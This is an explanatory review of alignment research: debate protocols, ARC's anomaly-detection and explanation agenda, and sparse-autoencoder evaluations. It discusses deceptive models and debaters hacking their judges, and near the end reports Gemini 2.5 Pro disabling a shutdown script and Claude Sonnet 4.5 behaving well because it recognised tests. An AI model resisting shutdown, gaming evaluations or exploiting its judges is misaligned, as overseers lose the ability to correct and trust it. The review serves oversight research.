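- **Completeness.** If Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims and has a stable argument, she can earn at least a certain reward whatever Bob does. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the human judge. Later rounds are worth more, so this outweighs anything Alice lost earlier.
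- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward low if she is often wrong. Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice, and her argument doesn't have to be stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. In the earlier example, where a debater says 66 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is about 4. In a proof with 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make it certain that one is wrong.

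The first preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem still has practical limits. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs access to the right answers, so nobody can run it. Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. Irving said that a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob had no way to answer.

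### Should the protocol change anyone's mind about obfuscation?

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but she commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement that the result should not substantially change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title somewhat misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes why the result should not change people's views much. He suggested that if people had feared that dishonest debaters would win, the proof that Bob can stop them should be significant news to most of them.

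Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. It is easy to stop dishonest arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but hard to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. The new protocol rejects those too, and she did not think it solved the examples in the 2020 post.

Barnes and Pfau agree on most of what the theorem says, but how much it changes someone's view of debate depends on what they believed before. The theorem is good news for someone who thought obfuscation made debate unsafe. Someone who thought, like Barnes, that obfuscation made debate much less useful still needs to know how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't address.

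Barnes described two ways that debate could still succeed. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest debaters can usually find several independent lines of evidence. She suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have done this more. But there are probably exceptions, and she mentioned Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any mistake in it. That level of understanding separates the proof about the primality test from the search for factors.

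Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would cover some of the most fragile arguments, but not long chains of informal reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation also occurs in amplification, but their solution is harder to carry over. Their protocol works by making Alice bet against Bob's estimates, so amplification would need some other way to express and test uncertainty about the parts of a question.

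### New theory and experiments in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the prover-estimator rules on multiple-choice questions about long texts. The training failed, and they argue that scale alone would not have fixed it. The theorem describes the outcome ideal players would reach, but ordinary training by gradient descent may never reach it.

The protocol by Li and colleagues, which lets an opponent win by showing that an argument is too fragile, may be easier to train. Under the 2025 protocol, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Bob also only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to choose a subclaim at random with the right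 probabilities. He doesn't have to estimate which subclaims are true. For an argument with three levels and 99 subclaims at each split, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. But the protocol covers the same class of problems as before, so Barnes's objection still applies.

Most recent experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge, and their results depend heavily on that judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was good enough to judge debates between copies of the newer Opus 4.6.

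Weak AI judges may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, all concerning ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people correct their mistakes but did not help the models correct theirs. A disappointing result with an AI judge is therefore only weak evidence that debate would fail with people, and probably even weaker evidence about other methods.

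Training can also lead to judge hacking, where debaters learn to exploit the judge. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, from July 2026, found that reinforcement learning made the debaters' proposed answers more accurate but also produced judge hacking. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, another 2026 project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. The researchers selected the arguments that did best with weaker judges, and accuracy rose. Where selection led to judge hacking, longer debates reduced it.

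The same project found that optimizing both debaters worked no better, within the margin of error, than optimizing one against a fixed critic. If this holds more widely, much of debate's practical benefit comes from having a critic at all, and simpler methods that train a model against criticism could have the same benefit. But they would lack debate's theoretical guarantees, which assume that both sides argue well.

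These tasks have answers that a computer can check, so researchers can measure whether debate helped. Debate would matter most on tasks without such a check, and Kenton and colleagues list these "fuzzy" tasks among the next things to try. Obfuscation may also be harder to avoid there, since it is easier to hide an error in a vague argument.

Some theorists have reached a conclusion close to the one Barnes and Christiano drew in 2020. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from learning facts about the world that people haven't, and that learning should therefore be central to research on supervising AI. If so, better rules for searching through an argument will help only when a model can turn what it has learned into an argument.

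## Did ARC's obstacles carry over to interpretability?

ARC's obstacles carry over to interpretability research that aims to explain everything a network does, but researchers with more modest aims can avoid most of them. In 2022, before it knew how its own research would turn out, ARC predicted that whatever blocked its plan would probably block interpretability too. We can therefore compare the prediction with what happened.

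Barnes and Christiano had turned away from debate because a model may have knowledge it can't support with arguments, and ARC's plan starts from the same difficulty.

### A diamond in a vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The predicted images may look identical whether the diamond will stay in place or a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake, and ARC wants to know which outcome the model expects.

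Developers could train a second system to answer "Is the diamond there?", but they can only grade the answers they can check. A system that reports what people would conclude from the pictures would get the same grades as one that reports the model's own information about the diamond.

ARC wants to use explanations instead, in an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose developers have many cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with anything. In these cases, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC would look for a heuristic explanation of how the network's numbers produce this pattern, then test whether the same explanation covers each new prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement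 of atoms has changed.

Developers can write the test using the model's loss, which measures how badly the model does on a case. Let G(loss | π) be an estimate of the loss that uses only the facts in an explanation π. Developers choose π so that G correctly estimates a low average loss on the trusted cases. They then apply G to a new case where the model also did well. If the estimate is low, the usual reasons explain the good result. If it is high, the model did well for some other reason, and the developers should investigate.

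The same explanations might also reveal rare catastrophes. In the October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described a model that behaves well unless it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realize that it was being tested. Someone who understood its internal structure might find three neurons that each check a different detail, and see that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, without having to invent an article that fools it.

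This kind of understanding can greatly reduce the testing needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it directly. If they know about the three conditions, they can measure each one separately with about three million runs in total.

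### What ARC predicted

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations, and checking whether a particular behavior fits one. ARC considered finding explanations the main technical risk, and this was the task it expected to share with mechanistic interpretability.

ARC's argument begins with a simple case in which researchers find a single neuron that represents whether a person is standing in front of a camera. The neuron is active when a person is likely to be there, and its activity makes the model predict a face. Interpretability researchers would count this as explaining the prediction, and ARC could use the same neuron to distinguish a real face from a tampered camera. ARC did not expect real models to have such a neuron, but it argued that both programs would have to find the model's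 representation of people, however complicated it was.

ARC also asks for less than most interpretability researchers do, because it accepts explanations as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. If researchers can't find any explanation, they can't find one that people understand.

ARC was only "tentatively optimistic" that obstacles to its plan would have counterparts in interpretability. It acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, since ARC's explanations must also meet a formal standard, and an explanation that satisfies a human researcher might not meet it. ARC could therefore get stuck on a problem that interpretability researchers never have to solve.

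ARC already knew of one reason why explanations might be hard to find. It had hoped that an explanation would never need to be larger than the model, so that developers could search for the two in parallel. The Game of Life is a counterexample. In this simulation, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a regularity might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which would make it larger than the rules. ARC answered that such a pattern only matters if it turns up often, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the search will always be feasible.

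ARC also raised the more worrying possibility that there is no efficient way to distinguish good actions from sensor tampering, even with perfect labels to learn from. If so, any method that relies on training a system to recognize tampering would fail, including methods that never look inside the model. ARC had neither a strong argument against this possibility nor a convincing example of it.

### Facts that have no deeper explanation

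David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. He had put off writing about the agenda while he was there because he never felt he fully understood the plan. After leaving, he wrote three posts about ARC's obstacles, which ARC recommended to its readers in May 2025.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was what ARC calls empirical regularities. If someone types "Barack" into the language model GPT-2, it is likely to continue with "Obama". The reasons Obama became famous lie in American history, and the network contains only the fact that one word usually follows the other. An explanation of the network therefore has to include this fact without explaining it. But if the method allows unexplained facts like this, it might also allow "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to". That would hide what ARC wants to detect, which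 is a deceptive model that behaves well in tests for a bad reason.

Interpretability researchers also encounter facts that a network has memorized, but they can judge when to stop looking for a deeper explanation. Someone studying how GPT-2 completes "Barack" can record the association and move on. The problem is much more serious for ARC, which needs an automatic rule that makes this decision correctly throughout a network. It becomes equally serious for interpretability only if researchers try to automate a complete account of a model.

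ARC's proposed answer was to score explanations by how much of the important behavior they covered, and to give the search a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to write such a score. For example, a model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. Gravity explains both, so a score that rewards deeper explanations could lead the search to Newton's theory. The search could use up its whole budget on science the model had not learned before it reached the part of the explanation about deception.

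ARC often made the problem easier by assuming that developers had a slow but trustworthy system that could recognize bad outputs. Matolcsi doubted that this would help much. A fast chess program may often choose the same moves as an algorithm that searches every continuation, because both are good at chess. But he could not imagine matching the fast program's internal activity to steps in the algorithm's search. So even a perfect standard for good moves might not show where in the fast program to look for sabotage.

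Matolcsi also expected false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with tiny robots, which never appeared in the trusted cases, and the AI defends the diamond with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether it is safe for the usual reason. Others at ARC agreed that very strange situations would trigger false alarms, but Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill might. He also thought a narrow definition of "the usual reason" might be the only way to catch a scheming AI. If such an AI always does whatever will gain it the most power later, it has the same reason for behaving well in training as for attacking its developers afterwards.

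ARC suggested that developers could distinguish tampering from honest but unusual behavior by removing parts of the AI's plan and checking whether the predicted camera images become inconsistent. Half-finished tampering usually produces inconsistent images, because the AI has altered one camera and not another. If the AI is honestly guarding the diamond and developers remove half of its actions, the robber may succeed, but the images will still match. Matolcsi found this clever but noticed that it fails if the robber is also attacking the cameras. Removing half of an honest AI's actions could then leave half of the cameras undefended, which would produce the same inconsistencies as tampering. ARC had no solution to this problem.

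False alarms carry over to interpretability more directly than ARC's other obstacles. Any method that treats unusual internal activity as a warning has to distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless, whether or not people can interpret the activity. A linear probe for one specific property can avoid the general problem, but its developers need to know in advance what to look for.

Hilton, who helps lead ARC's research, partly agreed with Matolcsi. In his first reply, he said he was most worried about false alarms, tiny probabilities getting lost in the noise of an estimate, and the "whole minefield" of empirical regularities. He defended the agenda by pointing to a more limited goal, a formal theory of explanation that works convincingly on neural networks. He argued that such a theory, like a complete mechanistic understanding of a model, would probably be useful for something.

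Matolcsi answered that even this goal would require a way to handle empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment, because developers train every model of concern on real-world data. But Hilton didn't think handling these regularities was harder than explaining networks, and he expected the problem to become clearer once ARC had a working theory of explanations. So he still favored working mostly on explanations first, with some parallel work on empirical regularities.

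### The search for a definition

ARC also had trouble defining a good explanation. It wanted an algorithm, G, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, G should return 90, which is 4.5 for each of the twenty digits. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the guess to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 should bring it back to 90.

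ARC hoped to narrow down what G must be by requiring that it can't predict its own errors. If G could tell that a guess was probably too low, it should already have raised it. One way to write this is

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

where Π is the set of arguments. But G could pass this test with a trick, by recognizing expressions that contain its own output and treating them as a special case. The test also doesn't determine what G should guess about simple quantities.

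So ARC tried a more objective version, in which G's errors must average zero over a chosen collection of quantities. It examined this version on two problems, one of them estimating the permanent of a matrix, a number similar to the determinant. It ran into barriers on both, even when the arguments were few and simple. ARC rejected this version too and left open how to formalize the idea.

This negative result provides almost no evidence about interpretability, because researchers can find out how a network does something without an algorithm that weighs every possible argument about every mathematical quantity. The result isn't strong evidence against ARC's wider program either, since another definition might work.

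Some critics doubted there was anything to define. Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left thinking that it was trying to merge two unrelated subjects, logic and statistics. Simple statistical patterns appear in mathematics and in nature, but they also appear in the coloring of cats, so finding them in a subject doesn't imply that a deep theory connects that subject to statistics.

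Vaintrob changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that surprising mathematical facts have reasons. Suppose a circuit takes a long input, gives a five-bit output, and never outputs 00000. A random function would almost certainly output 00000 for some input, so we should expect a reason why this circuit never does. The circuit may always set the last bit to 1, which we can prove from its code. Or the last bit may depend on only three input bits. Those three bits have eight possible settings, so the last bit would always be 1 in one out of 256 such circuits. That makes chance a believable explanation. A full theory of why circuits behave surprisingly would need both kinds of explanation, so Vaintrob now thinks that logic and statistics belong together here.

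Vaintrob retracted his claim that the question made no sense, but he kept several other objections. Cryptography can give a circuit a surprising property that nobody can explain without a secret key, and some true mathematical statements have no proof. He expected the theory to be useful for interpretability only if ARC avoided such extreme cases and studied particular systems in detail. He also thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show that the approach was productive.

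### Competing with random sampling

ARC has since changed its goal. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC, probably Christiano, answered Matolcsi's objections one by one. The researcher described ARC's new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" and said this should help ARC succeed or fail faster.

ARC's main change is that it now expects to explain everything a network computes. It previously thought it might have to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. But then it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should not be accepted in the same way. ARC now accepts only facts about the outside world without explanation, such as which words tend to follow "Barack". Michael Winer of ARC argues that we can learn about the world from samples but should not trust samples of the model's behavior, because training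 may have shaped the model to fool us, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so.

This is a bolder position because ARC can no longer blame an empirical regularity if it fails to explain a network that works entirely inside a computer, on inputs with a known distribution.

ARC's new standard for explanations is the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network can achieve an error at least as low in about the same computing time, and that the explanation needs to be no longer than the network, up to a constant factor.

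An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, c and x. The algorithm has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the explanation is too short to list the answer for every c. The requirement is

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the output's variance

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation suggests 50%. It takes about 10,000 random samples to detect the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

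The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't formally defined the term, but the algorithm may never assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose there is reason to expect a network to output 0, but the algorithm checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. It should estimate the average as only 100/2ⁿ unless it finds a reason for the pattern. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. This seemingly extreme rule matters because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tests.

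The new standard makes it less urgent to decide what deserves explaining. The explanation covers only the network's structure, and the algorithm can work out unimportant details by using more computing time. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include. It hopes to include roughly those the model learned, but has given this question much less attention.

It also acknowledges that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one. Matolcsi had pointed out that an explanation such as "the new system was told to protect the diamond" would not show how the system would do so. The returning researcher agreed and said that ARC offers a way to align current kinds of AI, but no guarantee about what those systems build.

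### The 2026 results

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They set the connection strengths at random and estimated each network's average output without running it on any inputs.

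Their algorithm starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It tracks the average activity of the units, how pairs of units vary together, and more complicated statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of these statistics improves the estimate but takes longer.

For a network n units wide and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small ε and a polynomial activation function (the rule each unit applies to its input). In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each and a more common activation function, the algorithms beat sampling over a 10-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

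Rare events matter more for safety, and sampling is especially bad at estimating them. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a combination lock. If we guess that a random combination has no chance of opening it, our error is tiny, but we still don't know whether a working combination exists. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new algorithm, using about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. If N is one million, such an event has a one-in-100-million chance, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

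In practice, the algorithms often take longer than sampling because ARC did little to optimize them for real hardware. Their advantage also shrinks in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this did no better than ordinary training.

Most importantly, a random network has hardly any structure to explain. Training can make complicated relationships between many units important, and the algorithm would not account for these unless an explanation identified them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. It still needs the inductive step, a way to update the explanation each time training changes the network. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final set of connections, but it had not fully solved even that case.

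ARC's current best guess is that structure should be a compressed description. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could in principle reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network. That program would take a very long time to run, so a useful explanation might also need longer programs that run faster. In June 2026 Winer admitted that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

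### How far has the prediction held?

One obstacle ARC has described applies to interpretability almost unchanged. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. According to Winer, if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to get around this by watching the network throughout training and recording each structure as it forms, which researchers who start with a finished model can't do.

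But this may not matter much in practice, because ordinary training has no step designed to scramble the weights. Researchers may still be able to learn a lot from most finished models. ARC's solution is also expensive for developers who want to keep using a model they trained years ago. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask them to train a new one from scratch.

ARC's experiments are a weaker parallel. Before its work on random networks, ARC tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models with about a million parameters. These probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. ARC's best method for using internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which tests inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects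 for that selection.

ARC's method lost to a simpler one, but this is a poor test of what a real explanation could do, because the method used only the final layer's activity. Hilton hopes that future methods will make much more use of the earlier layers. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders also lost to a simpler method, but the two results may not reflect a common difficulty in turning knowledge of a network's internals into a practical advantage.

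ARC's program has also diverged from other interpretability research. In 2022, ARC expected its difficulties to resemble those of causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research for testing explanations of a network's behavior. By 2025, ARC was contrasting its own aim, a full understanding that only an algorithm can use, with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability researchers want. Hilton has offered the sampling standard to those researchers as a way to measure their explanations, but they don't have to meet it. Finding one dangerous feature in a model is useful even if the researcher can't estimate the model's average output.

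Christiano now makes a similar distinction. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that only ambitious interpretability resembles ARC's agenda. He groups less ambitious interpretability with research on detecting misalignment and on how training shapes behavior, which faces different risks.

If ARC fails, the implications for ambitious interpretability will depend on how it fails. Evidence that explanations are usually much harder to find than the behaviors they explain would count against both programs. If ARC instead found explanations that people could use, but couldn't make them accurate enough to match sampling, that would count much less against interpretability. Winer thinks the next thing to look for is a good toy example of structure in a simple model, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

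## What did the disappointing results on sparse autoencoders change?

The disappointing results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to move most of its effort elsewhere, and contributed to its later decision to stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Other researchers reacted less, and Anthropic was still using SAEs to examine its models in 2026. ARC had predicted that interpretability researchers would have trouble similar to its own in finding explanations, but the DeepMind team's doubts came instead from testing whether SAEs were useful for anything practical.

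### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model's activity at one point in a text is a list of numbers, x. An SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list, z, with one number for each feature. Most of these numbers are zero. Each feature also has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's number in z and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In one standard version, training minimizes the loss

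L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

where M is the number of features. The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second part charges for every feature in use, and λ sets the price. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the intuition behind the charge: a large collection of texts may cover a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few.

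Suppose a network has two units but represents three concepts: dogs as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and French as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, so its activity is hard to interpret by itself. A legal text in French produces (−1, 0), which an SAE with these three directions can rewrite as one part law and one part French. A text about dogs produces (1, 0), which the SAE can rewrite as one part dogs, or as two parts dogs, one part law and one part French. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first, which is the description a person would give.

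Real SAEs are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a small language model whose activity at each layer consists of 2,304 numbers. To label so many features, researchers typically show another language model the texts that activate each feature most strongly and ask what those texts have in common.

A neural network can represent more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described overcoming superposition as a foundation for the rest of mechanistic interpretability. If researchers could translate any of a network's activity into readable features, they could look for signs of deception, trace how one concept leads to another, or change a model's behavior by turning a feature up or down. Anthropic showed that the last was possible by making a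 chatbot bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in all its responses.

### Google DeepMind's test

The DeepMind team had invested heavily in SAEs but couldn't check whether the SAEs' features were correct, because nobody knows what a language model's true features are. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a practical task on which a good SAE should have an advantage. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They published their results as informal notes in March 2025.

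The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from a different distribution, which included harmful requests disguised in new ways and new kinds of harmless requests that looked dangerous.

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the model's activity, so it may learn patterns that just happen to accompany harmful prompts in the training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to be less prone to this mistake, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

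The opposite happened. The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature failed to fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a probe could fit the training data and handle new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, but extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

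Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed such patterns before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed.

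The experiment was well run, but Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs lost. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with only a few features. Or the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned distorted versions of them, which better training might fix.

### The probing study

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested the same idea on 113 datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline made the front page. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the DeepMind test, so the two are not completely independent.

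The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and then scored it on another. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder by giving the probes as few as two training examples, making one answer much more common than the other, flipping up to half of the labels, or testing the probes on unfamiliar data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage under any of these conditions.

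Several promising results shrank or disappeared when the researchers compared SAEs with stronger methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text, and on 19.6% when they used the whole text. That share fell to 8.7% once a standard method could use the whole text too. An SAE feature also exposed mislabeled sentences in a grammar dataset, but an ordinary probe revealed the same problem. The researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes it less likely that they biased the tests against SAEs.

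A commenter objected that even an ideal SAE might fail this test. The study used the same layer of the model for every task, and some concepts may not exist as a few clear features at that layer, though standard methods can still combine many weak clues. Someone replied that the results matter little to people who only want to discover features, but make SAEs "substantially less useful for practical tasks".

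### Why several weak results were enough

The DeepMind team was worried by how rarely SAEs beat simple methods on any task. It did not consider its own experiment a sufficient reason to change course. Nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs, so it wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update". But SAEs had also done worse than simple methods at removing dangerous knowledge from models, detecting deception, and steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to influence what it writes. Most of the clear wins for SAEs were in narrow or contrived settings, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code expression.

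Suppose, for illustration, that SAEs are either a major advance that would win on 40% of sensible tasks or a minor one that would win on 10%, and that we start out thinking the two are equally likely. One loss lowers the probability of a major advance from 50% to 40%, and five independent losses lower it to about 12%. The real tests were not independent, though. The DeepMind test, the main experiments in the probing study and the best-known test of steering all used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that DeepMind had released, so a flaw in that collection could explain several losses. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with a Llama model and another group's SAEs, so such a flaw probably isn't the whole explanation.

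The team also doubted that methods related to SAEs, such as transcoders and crosscoders, would transform the field soon, if ever. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict a later layer's activity from an earlier one, and a crosscoder learns features shared by several layers or models. In March 2025, the team inferred this mainly from the mechanism these methods share with SAEs. By December, it said it had found that they had similar strengths and weaknesses.

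The experiment made linear probes look more promising. The team was surprised that a method needing so little compute could detect something as complicated as harmful intent, and expected that developers could already use probes to monitor their most capable models. Its doubts about SAEs therefore did not extend to all methods for studying a model's internals.

The team thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though it was careful not to call them useless. It found fundamental flaws very hard to tell from fixable ones, and it recommended that people still working on SAEs study those flaws instead of pursuing small improvements in reconstruction.

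### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and wanted to work directly on problems that could affect whether advanced AI goes well. SAEs were its main example of what had gone wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. In hindsight, it said, nobody knew what a somewhat lower reconstruction error was good for, and the team had learned much more from tests on practical tasks.

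SAEs were only part of the reason for the change. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error did not appear to be disappearing. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts partly compensate, making it harder to tell what the disabled part did. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps, though the behavior of such models is more useful to study. The team said its strongest argument for the new approach was that the approach seemed to be having an impact.

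Under this approach, researchers choose a long-term goal and then a proxy task for it. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another group to identify it. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. They can also follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they have learned something real.

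The team used this approach to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its internal activity.

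The team called reverse-engineering networks one bet among several and did not ask everyone to stop, but it argued that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with practical tasks. It wanted to judge ambitious work by practical results too, and many of its critics objected to that.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example was Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior on existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

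Anthropic's researchers wanted to see how the model would behave without awareness of being tested. One way is to compare its internal activity on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe a scenario as real or fictional. The difference gives a steering vector, which researchers can subtract while the model processes other prompts. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

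Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic tried steering with both SAE features and pairs of prompts, and could reduce how often the model mentioned being tested. The DeepMind team reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. The team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, so it counted the result as another disappointment. But the SAEs did provide evidence that the model's awareness of testing was growing, because features related to testing became active more often during the later stages of training.

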